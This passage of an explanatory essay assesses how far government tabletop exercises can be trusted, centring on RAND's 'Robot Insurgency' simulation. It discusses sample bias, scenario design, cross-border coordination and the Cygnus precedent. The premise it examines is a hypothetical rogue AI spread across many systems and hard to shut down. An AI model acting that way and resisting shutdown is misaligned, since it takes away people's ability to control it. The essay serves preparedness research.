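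Disputes over authority were probably milder than they would be in reality, because RAND's players only had to recommend an action. Nobody had to find a legal power, sign an order or persuade a company to obey it. Players who had to coordinate across borders did worse. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports on a NATO exercise in which some participants were in Poland and others joined from their home countries. The teams had trouble coordinating across time zones, and an observer said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". The exercise dealt with cyber, physical and information attacks rather than a rogue AI, but a response to an AI running in several countries would face the same coordination problems.

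The evidence on public communication is limited. The European finding is the most practical because it implies that, before issuing a general warning about AI, officials should tell hospitals which connections to cut.

### How far to trust an exercise

Fifty players are a small sample, and two-thirds of those in Robot Insurgency were analysts. They came from organisations that study AI risk or security, so they may have accepted the premise more readily than a sceptical finance minister would. The opinions of a dozen people in a discussion are not independent, and one persuasive player can change its direction. RAND also altered the scenario slightly between sessions, which makes the four groups harder to compare.

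Whoever writes the scenario also decides what the AI can do. RAND's players concluded that a response might be nearly impossible, partly because RAND had told them the agents were already everywhere. If the scenario had described a less capable AI confined to two data centres, the players might have been confident and shut it down quickly. Neither result would be evidence of how capable a real rogue AI would be.

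Players in a simulation don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. A player can recommend cutting off a city's power without facing the families of the patients who die. In the Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, an expert named Fotescu said that a game could not recreate the emotion of wartime. Players can also ask for new capabilities without paying for them. Almost any exercise will end with a request for faster analysis and stronger infrastructure, so these requests give a government little help in deciding which to buy first.

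Defenders of exercises accept much of this. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful precisely when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and that governments will probably make much of their policy on advanced AI in response to crises. On this view, an exercise can show which plans are missing before they are needed, even if its scenario never comes true. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 and early 2026. No such attack took place, but the players' inability to say which systems to unplug first was still a real problem.

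This defence is more convincing for some findings than for others. An official can check whether a shutdown list or a response plan exists without believing the scenario. Real investigators have taken days to identify attackers, which supports the finding about attribution. But the players' willingness to cooperate with China is poor evidence of what a president would do, because they risked nothing by trusting Beijing.

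Finding a gap also does not guarantee that anyone will fill it. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. The government did not publish the findings until October 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic.

RAND intends to repeat Robot Insurgency with better-developed plans, and may let players identify the attacker quickly, to see whether these changes help. That would produce stronger evidence. A government could go further by giving serving ministers a six-hour ultimatum without warning, on an ordinary working day, and timing everything from the first telephone call to an engineer's confirmation that a test machine is off.
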